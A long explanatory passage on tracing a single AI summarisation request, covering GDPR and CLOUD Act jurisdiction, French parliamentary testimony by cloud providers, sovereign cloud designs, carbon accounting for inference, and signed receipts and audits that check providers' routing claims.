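Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, an American company's subsidiary in Paris makes a transfer if it sends the data to its parent or to a US agency. Processing the data in Paris is not a transfer merely because the parent might receive a disclosure order. The employer must still consider that risk beforehand, because the GDPR allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

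### Schrems II and transfers to the United States

If the vendor had chosen global routing and the summary had run in Virginia, the employer would have needed a legal ground for the transfer. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's.

The Court of Justice has twice struck down such decisions for the United States, both times in cases that began with complaints about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer. In *Schrems II*, of July 2020, it annulled the Privacy Shield decision because American surveillance under section 702 and Executive Order 12333 went beyond what was strictly necessary, and because Europeans had no effective way to challenge it before an independent court.

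The court still let companies transfer data under standard contractual clauses, which are promises that the Commission has approved, but the exporter had to check whether the destination's law allowed the recipient to keep those promises. If it didn't, the exporter had to add protection, such as encryption, or stop sending the data.

The current arrangement is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in July 2023. It covers only American companies that have certified to the US Department of Commerce that they comply with the framework. It relies on a 2022 executive order that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and creates a Data Protection Review Court for complaints.

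Philippe Latombe, a member of the French National Assembly, challenged the framework, and the EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court assessed the decision on the facts as they stood in 2023, so its ruling offers little reassurance about later events. In January 2025, for example, the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps supervise the framework.

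An employer that relies on the framework should save dated proof of the company's certification, since the company could leave the framework or the court could annul it. Standard clauses are a sensible fallback, but they don't bind the US government either.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may still have another ground for the transfer. A cloud company with neither could face contempt proceedings in the United States for refusing a US order, or a fine in Europe of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for obeying it.

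### What the Data Act makes cloud providers publish

The EU Data Act extends some of this protection to non-personal data, such as a machine's design or a company's sales forecast. Two of its articles, 28 and 32, are relevant to tracing, and both have applied since 12 September 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Switching Under the EU Data Act* gives that date for the whole chapter containing Article 28.

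Under Article 28, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 6 (Art. 23 - 31)*, a cloud provider must state on its website which jurisdiction the infrastructure for each of its services is subject to. It must also publish there a general description of its measures against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU, where that access would conflict with European law. The provider must keep this information up to date and list the website in its contracts.

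Suppose the cloud company states in its notice that its Paris infrastructure is subject to French jurisdiction. This would be true, but the employer would learn little from it beyond the infrastructure's location. Because the article refers to the infrastructure, a provider may interpret it as covering only territory and leave out its American parent. For a service that routes requests across the EU, the notice would list several countries without showing where the summary was processed. The notice would be more useful if it also listed the home country of every company that controls the operator and the foreign disclosure laws that apply to the operator.

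Providers also make voluntary statements. Arnaud David of AWS quoted one under oath at a May 2026 hearing, recorded in the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Each of AWS's half-yearly transparency reports ends with the statement that no request has led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. This is more informative than naming a country, and David said that it covers secret requests. But the statement describes only the past and doesn't mention individuals' data. A customer can't infer from it that AWS would be entitled to refuse a future order.

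Article 32 also requires providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign government access that conflicts with European law. Hogan Lovells give encryption and audits as examples. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and give proportionate reasons, allows a court to review the provider's objections, and allows that court to take account of interests that EU law protects. The provider must then disclose only the minimum. It must also tell the customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

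While the law was still a draft, DOT Europe's *EU Data Act Joint Industry Concerns* (2023) warned that cloud providers don't know what their customers' data contains and can't separate personal from non-personal data, and that government requests rarely target only one kind. The Frankfurt document fits this description, since it might contain both a sales forecast and the names of the people who wrote it. A provider that received an order for it would have to satisfy both Article 32 and the GDPR.

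### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

The best-known statement about these conflicts comes from a French inquiry into public procurement, which heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, on 10 June 2025 (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025). He was asked whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data entrusted to Microsoft by public bodies through UGAP, France's central purchasing agency, would never go to the US authorities without the French authorities' explicit agreement.

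The French Senate's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route* quotes Carniaux as answering "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir", which the Senate's English version translates as "No, I cannot guarantee that."

The rest of the answer received less attention. heise's *Not sovereign* reported that Carniaux added that this had never happened. Carniaux also explained that Microsoft checks every request and can refuse legally unfounded ones. Microsoft must comply with valid requests, and it needs the US authorities' permission to tell the customer.

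*Microsoft admits it 'cannot guarantee' data sovereignty* (Kunert, 2025) describes the implication for the rest of the EU. The same reasoning applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, so Microsoft's inability to guarantee data sovereignty stems more from US law than from Microsoft itself.

At the same hearing, Microsoft's technical director for the public sector said that European customers' data had stayed in the EU since January 2025, even during processing, under a contractual guarantee. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* quotes both statements. Both can be true because a company can keep data in Europe and still have to obey an order for it. Microsoft has since made an exception to the guarantee on processing with flex routing, which lets some Copilot requests run outside the EU at peak times.

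#### The hearing of May 2026

Eleven months later, a National Assembly inquiry chaired by Latombe put similar questions to Microsoft, Google and AWS, again under oath. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether a company must hand over French data if it has exhausted its appeals and an American judge has upheld the demand.

Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft contests such demands in court and often can't read the data. She said it had never disclosed data from a European public administration and, for private companies, had "one case in the last three years". David called the question hypothetical for AWS because it had disclosed no such data. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes gave the most direct answer, saying that Google cooperates with judges wherever it operates, including American ones. Chatelain concluded that all three companies would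 comply, and the law supports that conclusion.

Microsoft's single case may be consistent with Carniaux's statement at the 2025 hearing that no European company had been affected. The case could have arisen after that hearing, or the two witnesses could have been counting different things. De Bilbao didn't name the company's country or say what data Microsoft disclosed.

De Bilbao also told the inquiry that the CLOUD Act requires evidence of a serious crime, such as terrorism or child abuse, which makes the law sound narrower than it is. A warrant requires probable cause of a crime, while the Act's "serious crime" condition applies to requests that foreign governments make under its agreements.

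Google may publish the number of intelligence orders it receives only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and its French staff don't know the exact numbers. Latombe doubted that companies could give exact totals when some orders are secret, and said that if the totals were right, the two American laws would seem to serve no purpose.

American orders are also only a small part of the requests providers receive. French authorities send Google nearly 15,000 requests for information a year, and Google answers about 80% of them. A French user with no American connections is much more likely to have their data disclosed to the French state than to the American one, and choosing a French provider doesn't prevent this.

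### Four designs for a sovereign cloud

A "sovereign cloud" is a service that its supplier presents as protected from foreign governments. The term has no single legal definition, and products that carry it differ greatly in ownership and technology:

| Design | Examples | Claim | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subsidiary | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | European staff run it, and it can work in isolation | An American parent still owns it |
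| Local licensee | Bleu, S3NS | The US supplier has no ownership stake or no vote | It depends on American software |
| Wholly local operator | OVH, Scaleway | It has no American parent | It has fewer services and may have foreign branches |
| Customer-held keys | An ordinary US cloud with an outside key store | The provider can't read what it must hand over | A model has to read the text |

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. Julien Lépine of AWS told the National Assembly that it is physically and operationally separate from the company's other infrastructure, and that only European staff run it day to day. It offers more than 100 services, including AI, and could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world.

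These arrangements make it harder for the parent to obtain data secretly, but a US court could still order the parent to produce the data if it has "control" of it. American judges commonly assess control by asking whether a company has the legal right or practical ability to obtain the material. A parent that can replace a subsidiary's managers appears to have control. The managers could answer that European law forbids them to obey, and the court would then weigh that conflict, but it wouldn't have to withdraw the order.

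The ownership objection is weaker when a local company licenses the technology. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology on machines disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Thales, whose largest shareholder is the French state, controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto.

S3NS obtained SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025, after five years of work. SecNumCloud is the French cybersecurity agency's standard for sensitive data, which includes protection from foreign law. Geraud de Lescazes told the Assembly that Google itself could never qualify, because its nationality and capital are American.

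The Senate inquiry nevertheless rejected Bleu as a solution because, in its view, the arrangement prolongs France's dependence on American technology and leaves the country exposed if the supplier cuts off access. According to PPC Land, Microsoft's witnesses acknowledged that a break in the American technology links would affect Bleu. This illustrates Cruzes's distinction between legal and operational sovereignty. A licensee can be safe from a disclosure order but still need foreign updates to maintain its service.

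Using a wholly local operator keeps American suppliers out of daily operations, though the chips usually still come from one. It may also cost more or take longer to set up. When France chose Microsoft to host its national health-data platform, a French alternative appeared to meet the security requirements but would have taken five to eight months longer, with higher production costs. The Senate inquiry thought the state should have accepted the delay and higher costs. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that France launched a tender in July 2025 to move the platform.

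Local ownership doesn't fully protect data from foreign orders if the company does business abroad. In September 2025 an Ontario judge upheld an order requiring OVH, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, to give data from servers in France, the UK and Australia to Canadian police. OVH objected that French law forbade it to comply outside the treaty procedure, and contested the ruling. The dispute resembled the Microsoft Ireland case.

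The choice of design should depend on which risk concerns the customer. A licensee or local operator protects better against American disclosure orders than a subsidiary does. A customer worried about a sudden loss of service needs software it can keep running without the supplier. Microsoft and Google sell fully disconnected installations that include AI models, and Google says its version is popular in defence and finance.

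### Why keys protect stored data better than a computation

With customer-held keys, the customer encrypts a file and keeps the key in its own vault or with another company. The provider stores only the encrypted file. If a court orders the provider to hand over the file, the provider can comply fully, but investigators will be unable to read it. They would have to ask the customer for the key, which gives the customer a chance to object.

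That protection ends when the customer asks for a summary. The model converts the document's words into numbers, and it can't usefully calculate with them if the words are encrypted. The vendor must either send readable text or give the decryption software the key. The text is then readable, on equipment the provider controls, for the few seconds the computation takes.

De Bilbao stated that Microsoft can't supply data when the key is in the customer's vault. This is therefore convincing for a stored archive, but Microsoft might still be able to supply a document that the customer has just sent to an ordinary AI model.

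The short duration offers some protection, because a warrant for stored data can't recover text that the provider has already deleted. In many cases, the most exposed copies of the Frankfurt document would therefore be those that the vendor keeps. But abuse-monitoring logs and cached prompts can last longer than the computation. A surveillance order can also require a company to help capture future traffic, and deleting text quickly doesn't protect requests made after such an order arrives.

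Two technologies are designed to close the gap. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on scrambled data without decrypting it, but it requires so much more computing that it is impractical for large language models. Confidential computing protects the text in memory and lets the customer release a key only to software that the chip has attested. If the provider altered the software to copy the text, the attestation would change and the customer's system could withhold the key. AWS says its Nitro hardware similarly prevents its staff from reaching customers' data.

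This could make an order technically impossible to carry out, provided the customer checks the attestation and the chip resists tampering by its owner. The Frankfurt vendor received no attestation with the summary, so it can't rely on this protection.

### The law that applies to the Frankfurt summary

Suppose the vendor is a German company, its contract is with the cloud company's Irish subsidiary, and the contract chooses Irish law. The employer's list would then look like this:

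| State | Link to the request | What it can regulate | Whom it can most easily compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Employer, employee and vendor | Use of personal data, employment, business secrets | Employer and vendor |
| France | Machine in Paris | The data centre and conduct there | Local staff and the site's owner |
| Ireland | Subsidiary and contract | The contract and the subsidiary's data handling | Subsidiary |
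| United States | Parent company | Disclosure, sanctions and exports | Parent |

EU law applies in the first three states, so moving the request from Paris to Frankfurt would change little about data protection, though it would change which police force could seize the machine. The employer should also check whether the document mentions people in other states, since each may add a state to the list.

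The four states would matter in different disputes. If the summary revealed an employee's illness to the wrong person, the employee would normally complain to the German data-protection authority. A dispute about a failed service would go to the court named in the contract, which would apply Irish law. French investigators looking into a crime at the data centre could obtain a search warrant. An American prosecutor who wanted the document would serve the parent company in the United States.

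Only the last case creates a serious conflict. The parent would have to decide whether it controlled the Irish subsidiary's data, and then challenge the order or ask the prosecutor to approach the employer directly. The prosecutor could ask Ireland or France for help under a treaty, which avoids the conflict but can take months. If no copy of the text remained in the cloud, the parent could truthfully reply that it had only the log entry.

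If the summary had run in Virginia, the employer would have needed a legal ground for transferring the data to the United States, and American police could have seized the machine. EU-only routing solves the transfer problem, but it barely changes exposure under the CLOUD Act, because an American court could already reach the parent company. An employer worried about that exposure would have to change the operator or keep the document out of the cloud.

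American law can restrict access to the computation as well as compel disclosure. Sanctions can require a company to stop serving a customer, and the export rule of November 2026 can restrict who uses American-controlled chips abroad. Chatelain pointed out at the Assembly hearing that the United States had used legal tools designed to fight terrorism to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court. A customer at risk of such sanctions would worry more about losing the service than about who could read its documents.

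The employer can now record the four states and the evidence for each. The link to France is only as reliable as the provider's log, while public company records establish the link to the United States. The list needs a date, because a takeover, a new contract or a court ruling on transfers could change it even if the machines don't move.

### Computing in orbit

A data centre in space tests the procedure because it is outside every state's territory. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and ran one of Google's open-weight models on it. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so it might begin generating a summary above France and finish it above Poland.

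Neither country gains jurisdiction from this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, still in force, bars states from claiming sovereignty in space. Under Article VIII, the state that has a space object on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. For a satellite on the US registry, the first entry on the list changes from "France, because the machine is in Paris" to "United States, because of the registry".

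The other links to a state's law would remain if the hardware were in orbit. The GDPR would still cover the Frankfurt employer, because it is established in Germany. The CLOUD Act would still apply to an American operator, wherever the data is stored. The parties could still choose Irish law in their contract. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty also makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

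It is less clear whether sending personal data to a satellite counts as a transfer to a third country. The European Data Protection Board's test depends on where the receiving company is, so sending data to a satellite operated by an American company would probably be a transfer. If a German company used its own satellite on the German registry, there would be no foreign recipient. A German company's use of a satellite on the US registry would be harder to classify, because the company would be in the EU but the US would have jurisdiction over the satellite.

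The state of registry can also differ from the owner's home state. Only a launching state can register an object, and launching states include those that launch it, pay for the launch or provide the territory or facility. If several states qualify, they must agree on which one registers it. If an American company later sold the satellite to a buyer in a country that took no part in the launch, the United States would normally remain the state of registry and would need an agreement with the buyer's country about supervision.

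Enforcement would still take place on the ground. No inspector can visit the satellite, but a court can fine the operator, and a regulator can withdraw its radio licence. The country that hosts the ground station can order the station to stop relaying traffic, or can seize its equipment. An employer tracing an orbital request should therefore add the ground station's country to its list, even though no part of the model ran there.

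## Join the evidence into one record

The Frankfurt employer now has an operator, a region, an energy estimate, an emissions figure and a list of states. These come from different sources, which can all be accurate and still describe different requests. Suppose the employee asked for two summaries that afternoon, one run in Paris and the other in Stockholm. If the vendor provides the Paris log entry, the employer can't tell which summary it belongs to unless something in the entry also appears in the vendor's own record of the document.

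Two records can be matched if they share an item, such as a request number, a time or a serial number. The shared item is called a key, and matching the records by it is called a join. A full trace needs a chain of joins from an employee's document to an electricity meter and a set of contracts. If one join is missing, the trace stops there, even if the records on both sides are accurate.

### Who can make each join

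The keys sit in different systems, and no party can see all of them:

| Join | Shared key | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Document to request | Request number | Vendor |
| Request to time, region and token count | Request number | Vendor, from its cloud account |
| Request to contract terms | Date | Employer and vendor |
| Region to grid emissions | Region name and hour | Anyone |
| Request to building and chips | Internal scheduling records | Cloud company |
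| Chips to power readings | Serial number and time | Cloud company |
| Building to electricity meter | Meter number | Cloud company or landlord |
| Request to its share of a meter reading | None in use | Nobody |
| Request to a certificate | None in use | Nobody |

The employer depends on the vendor for the first two joins, so the vendor needs to save the request number of every attempt, including failed ones. If a first attempt timed out in Stockholm and a second succeeded in Paris, the document went to two countries under two request numbers, but only the second attempt produced a summary.

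Joining a cloud region to an electricity grid requires a lookup table, and Llopis-Garcia published an open one with his energy method. It covers 143 public cloud regions and 210 countries and economies, and includes 187 patterns for recognising model names and named fallbacks for a missing region. But a bill that gives only a monthly token total can be joined only to that month, so an employer who wants to trace one document still needs the log.

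Only the cloud company can use the request number to trace the work beyond the region, by looking up the machines that did it. If the company rents the building, it may also need the landlord's meter readings.

Nobody offers customers the last two joins. None of the four model services in Ansari's review reports energy for individual requests. He notes that power meters and chip sensors already exist, and attributes the lack of reporting to the vendors' product decisions. A provider that wanted to report this energy would also have to choose a rule for dividing each batch's energy among the users in that batch.

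### GreenPassport, a carbon record for one request

Lu's GreenPassport, proposed in September 2026, is an attempt at a joined record, but only for carbon. Its accounting fields cover the request, the model and hardware, the site, the electricity mix, the network route, the uncertainty and the rule for dividing shared energy. They also include a comparator, a local service that could have handled the same request. A second group of fields covers who issued the record, how long it is valid, whether anyone verified it independently and where its inputs came from. Neither group includes the operator's home country or the applicable law, so an employer would have to add both.

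The calculation has two parts:

emissions = computing energy × PUE × site's grid rate + data sent × network energy per unit of data × network's grid rate

Weak inputs earn only a weak label, and an independent verifier assigns it:

| Label | When a record gets it |
|---|---|
| Reject | A required field is missing, or the service couldn't lawfully or technically handle the request |
| Annual estimate | The record is complete, but there is no valid local comparator or the remote service isn't cleaner |
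| Scenario | The remote service looks cleaner, but only on public or assumed inputs, or the ranges overlap |
| Lower-carbon estimate | Disclosed or verified inputs show a robust difference |
| Green-eligible | Clean-electricity documents also meet the rules on timing or certificates, delivery and double counting |

A difference is robust if the highest plausible figure for the remote service is below the lowest plausible figure for the local one, so a provider can't earn a better label by leaving out its uncertainty. The verifier also checks for omitted operating hours, outdated certificates, and energy figures that are implausibly low for the speed of the service.

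The Frankfurt summary would currently be rated "reject" because nobody has told the employer which hardware or network route it used. If the employer filled in those fields with declared defaults and compared the summary with a service in Frankfurt, the rating could rise to "scenario". This is because France's grid is much cleaner than Germany's, although the inputs would still be public averages.

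#### How well it predicts energy

Lu fitted his energy formula to some models and tested it on others, using public measurements from the ML.ENERGY leaderboard for chat, science questions and code completion on two kinds of Nvidia chip. The formula's median percentage error was 23.0%, compared with 52.6% for the EcoLogits calculator. Its median error in watt-hours was only 15.5% lower, at 0.0169 compared with 0.0200.

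EcoLogits was slightly better at ranking configurations by energy use, with a rank correlation of 0.964 against 0.934. The two tools picked the most efficient configuration equally often. Lu's 90% uncertainty range was somewhat too narrow, covering only 84.0% of the test results.

The test used accelerator energy from a benchmark and left out cooling and networks. It shows that the formula transfers to other models on the same kinds of chip, but not how well it predicts energy use in a commercial service. Lu also reports that GreenPassport never gave a record a stronger label than its rules allowed in 20 constructed cases, which shows only that the software follows its own rules.

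#### The 88% reduction

In Lu's scenario, a US buyer sends a 10-kilobyte prompt and gets 500 tokens back, choosing between a local service and a hypothetical site in western China. Emissions are 0.1220 grams of CO2 equivalent for the local service and 0.0148 grams, or 88% less, for the Chinese site.

For the Chinese site, Lu assumed clean electricity at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 Wh of computing energy and a PUE of 1.2, which gives 0.0144 grams. The network adds 0.00038 grams. The local figure is consistent with the same energy and PUE on a grid at about 424 grams per kilowatt-hour, so nearly all the difference comes from the assumed electricity emissions. The 0.24 Wh equals Google's median, which already includes cooling, so anyone reusing the example should check whether applying the PUE counts cooling twice.

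The Chinese site's advantage falls to 35% when it is compared with a Google region in Oregon, which would cause 0.0229 grams. When Lu varied the assumptions in 50,000 combinations, the Chinese site was clearly cleaner than the local service in 42.5% of them and clearly dirtier in 12.4%, and the ranges overlapped in the rest. Lu classifies the result as a scenario under his own rules, and the buyer would need clean-electricity and route data for the same hour to support a stronger classification. An eastern Chinese site on the ordinary grid was clearly dirtier than the local service in 82.1% of combinations.

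In Lu's tests, the network's share of emissions rose from 0.25% for a short request to 66.27% for one that sent large documents. If the Frankfurt employee uploaded a scanned file of many megabytes, the 0.24 Wh estimate would leave out a substantial part of the electricity.

### The completed record for the Frankfurt summary

The employer's record for 4 December combines the results of all the earlier steps:

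| Fact | Value | Grade of evidence | Who could falsify it | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Matched to request EXAMPLE-4417 | Recorded by the vendor | Vendor | A signed receipt covering the request and answer |
| Time | 13:07:42 UTC | Recorded by the provider | Cloud company, or the vendor in its copy | A signed receipt with the time |
| Reseller | None listed | Promised by contract | Vendor | The cloud company's confirmation of whose account made the call |
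| Model | The model named in the log | Recorded by the provider | Cloud company | Attestation or a proof of the model used |
| Operator | US cloud company, through its Irish subsidiary | Recorded by the provider | Cloud company or vendor | Attestation tied to the operator's machines |
| Region | Paris | Recorded by the provider | Cloud company | An audit of log entries, or a timed reply signed by the chip |
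| Building and chips | Missing | None | – | Scheduling records, shown to an auditor |
| Landlord and chip owner | Missing | None | – | Leases and purchase records |
| Electricity used | 0.24 Wh (0.07 to 0.88) | Estimated | Nobody needs to; a wrong model class is enough | The provider's measured energy per million tokens |
| Location-based emissions | 0.005 g, using France's 2025 average | Estimated | Anyone who falsified the region | Metered energy and an hourly grid rate |
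| Contracted electricity | Missing | None | – | Hourly certificates for the Paris site |
| States with a claim | Germany, France, Ireland, United States | Contracts and company records; the log for France | Cloud company, for France | An independent check of the region |

The French grid rate and French jurisdiction both come from the region in the log, so they aren't independent evidence that the region is correct. If the summary had run in Frankfurt, its emissions would be 0.083 grams instead of 0.005 and France would drop off the list of states, but a reader couldn't detect the error in the log from the rest of the table or the cloud company's notice under the Data Act.

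The cloud company could falsify more of these facts than anyone else. It has little reason to lie about the time of one summary, but it might want to hide that it broke a promise about the region. An employer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on checking the region.

The employer should date the table and keep the supporting documents. It can revise an estimate if the provider later publishes better figures, but it can't recover a log entry once the vendor has deleted it.

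### The same request through a reseller

Suppose instead that the vendor sends the document to a reseller, which chooses among several clouds and allows global routing. Much of the record falls away:

| Fact | Direct, EU-only routing | Reseller, global routing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Recorded by the provider | Recorded by the vendor |
| Model | Recorded by the provider | Promised by the reseller |
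| Operator | Recorded by the provider | Missing; any cloud the reseller uses |
| Region | Paris, recorded by the provider | Missing |
| Electricity used | 0.24 Wh, estimated | 0.24 Wh, estimated |
| Location-based emissions | 0.005 g, estimated | Missing; 0.005 g in Paris but 0.177 g in Warsaw |
| States with a claim | Four | Germany, and others unknown |

The energy estimate is still usable because it is based on token counts and assumptions about the model. A log in the reseller's account may still record the operator and region, but the employer would have to ask the vendor, who would have to ask the reseller. If the reseller used Google's global address, there would be no record of the region.

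A dishonest reseller could also falsify the record. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) points out that the company choosing the provider also logs the reasons for its choice. That company could substitute a cheaper model, hide a switch to another provider or invent the token count. The paper cites a study of 428 such routers, which found that some inserted malicious code into the models' answers.

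They propose that the customer attach conditions to the request, such as allowing provider A first and provider B only if A times out. A protected program on the reseller's machine reads the conditions, makes the calls and signs a record of every attempt, the address it used, the token count and the charge. The customer's software checks the signature and confirms that the record matches the answer it received. The check would fail if the reseller went straight to B because B was cheaper, even though B was a permitted fallback.

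Signing adds little delay. The system added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile when it handled one request at a time. But the live evidence is limited, because the prototype on Amazon's cloud completed only 30 requests to real providers, each with a single permitted route.

The signed record could prove that the reseller called a provider's Frankfurt address, but not where the provider then ran the model or whether it used the model it named. A reseller can also withhold the record, which leaves the customer with an answer but no confirmed route.

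### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's review, also published in September 2026, covers twenty ways to govern inference. Six monitor it, seven verify claims about it and seven restrict it. He compared academic papers with the documentation of the four large model services, and rated fifteen of the mechanisms as deployable now, two as near-term, two as requiring research and one as speculative.

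"Currently deployable" means that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. Restricting inference to a jurisdiction qualifies, since all four services offer some control over location. But the definition doesn't require that an outsider can check whether the restriction worked. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second reviewer rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, which is reassuring, but seven is too few to show that the ratings are reliable.

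Ansari then asked how each mechanism would hold up against a dishonest developer, operator, user or person who retrains the model, at three levels of capability. For the mechanisms closest to tracing, his ratings against a dishonest operator are:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference restricted to a jurisdiction | Deployable | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
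| Regional routing records | Deployable | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Customer identity and request logs | Deployable | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Attested inference | Near-term | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Requires research | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| Energy reported for each request | Speculative | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

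The employer's evidence for Paris comes from the first two mechanisms, and both weaken quickly as the operator becomes more capable. They require the operator's cooperation, because the operator writes the routing software and the logs. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate and three partial against a state that runs its own service. Such a state can run the model on its own machines, outside the platform whose logs and limits the mechanisms rely on.

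Some of the ratings are hard to interpret. Ansari rated attestation as more effective against an operator of medium capability than against a weaker one, which is odd if the stronger operator can do everything the weaker one can. Ansari also rated mechanisms that no service yet sells as though vendors had finished them, so the ratings for attestation and per-answer certificates are generous.

For most commercial questions, it is reasonable to assume that the operator is cooperative. A large cloud company that falsified its region logs would save little money and risk lawsuits and the loss of its regulated customers. The assumption doesn't hold in treaty verification, where the operator may be the government under suspicion. Even a cooperative operator can make mistakes, as Anthropic did when it misrouted requests in 2025, so its logs still need occasional checking.

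### Signed receipts

A provider can edit its log after a dispute begins, but not a signed receipt that the customer already holds. In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), the service adds a signed statement to each answer without changing the rest of it. The signature covers hashes of the request and the complete answer, so the customer can detect a missing or altered passage. If a trusted intermediary rewrites the prompt or filters the answer, it adds its own signed statement describing the change.

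A signature over the whole answer would also cover other facts returned with it, such as the field Anthropic already includes for where inference ran. The provider could still enter the wrong location, but the customer would have the provider's signed claim about that particular request, which is better evidence in court than a line in a log the provider controls. Guan notes that a receipt doesn't prove which model weights or hardware produced the answer, and that its accuracy depends on the issuer's honesty.

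Receipts would also help with billing. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system in which the provider signs a usage record for each request and an auditor can later compare these records with the bill. The same signed token counts would improve energy estimates.

Other proofs could cover what an ordinary receipt leaves out:

- **The model.** *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary processor check that an answer came from a particular model configuration, including its hidden prompts. Its proof is meant to keep the weights, size and design of the model secret.
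- **The machine's owner.** Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the chip's attestation with a second signed statement from hardware that the cloud provider has certified. This ties the software to a particular machine in the provider's fleet and prevents an operator from combining valid statements from two machines. They built it for virtual machines on Intel processors in Google's cloud, so it doesn't yet cover a model spread over dozens of accelerators. The customer must still trust the provider to say where the machine is.

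The employer often wants to prove that something didn't happen, such as a copy of the document leaving the European Union. One receipt from Paris can't prove this, because another attempt may have run elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues suggest combining receipts to show what a set of chips did not do. This works only if the receipts cover all the chips' work, which would require much stricter record-keeping than signing individual answers.

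### The costs of finer tracing

**User privacy.** A joined record doesn't need to include the document's text, but it still shows who made a request, when, and roughly how long the document was. A month of these records would reveal a lot about an employee's working day. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance, which the law treats very differently from financial reporting. The vendor could reduce the risk by storing employees' names separately from the request records, joining the two only to answer a specific question, and deleting both after a fixed period.

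Public receipts can reveal which document a customer sent. Wang and Tian show that someone who suspects a request was one of two known documents can hash both and see which result matches the receipt, without breaking any encryption. Guan's system lets the customer add a random number to each request, which makes it harder to link two receipts for the same document. But the service repeats that number in its answer, so anyone who obtains the full receipt could still test a guess. Customers should keep receipts private and show them only to an auditor or a court.

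A record that identified the building and the machine would help an attacker choose a target. Rezabek and colleagues note that researchers with physical access have broken the protections of current chips using equipment that cost under $1,000. The employer rarely needs such detail. A timing check that placed the chip within 100 km of Paris would establish the country and the grid without disclosing an address.

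**Trade secrets.** Man, Jaffer and colleagues (2025), in *Emission Impossible*, propose a way to keep a data centre's total electricity use and each customer's share of it secret, by proving the result of a calculation while hiding the numbers that went into it. The calculation is:

customer's emissions = grid rate × data centre's total energy × customer's share

Suppose a data centre uses 10,000 kWh in an hour, a customer is responsible for 0.01% of it, and the grid's emissions rate is 19.6 grams per kilowatt-hour. The customer would receive a figure of 19.6 grams, with a cryptographic proof that the operator multiplied total energy, the customer's share and the grid rate, and that the energy figure came from a signed meter reading. The customer would not learn the total or its own percentage.

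This proof would provide part of the link between customers and meters, which nobody now offers, but it can't detect a meter that was installed incorrectly or that the operator left out. The operator could also invent customers and assign emissions to them. Man and colleagues want a further proof that all the shares add up to 100%, and a log in which each customer can find its own entry. Their worked example covers one meter and one customer, and they acknowledge that a single proof covering many of each would be too large to compute easily. The method would also need a rule for dividing each customer's emissions among its requests.

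*Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* suggests a related technique, secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. This technique could suit a cloud company and a landlord who each hold half the figures.

A request would be easiest to trace if it ran alone on one known machine with its own meter, but the provider would lose capacity because it couldn't batch requests or use spare machines elsewhere. It can avoid most of this loss by recording where the work ran instead of further restricting where it can run, unless the law or the customer's contract requires a particular place.

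#### What an auditor could check

Limiting access to one auditor helps with several of these drawbacks. If that auditor traces random log entries on behalf of all the provider's customers, only the auditor sees the scheduling records, addresses and meter readings, and nobody has to read any prompts.

An auditor could check a fairly small random sample of log entries. If all 300 entries in a sample traced to the right region, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1%. If a fault misrouted 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's did initially, a sample of that size would include at least one misrouted request about nine times out of ten. A dishonest provider might still prepare false scheduling records, so the auditor should send its own test requests without warning.
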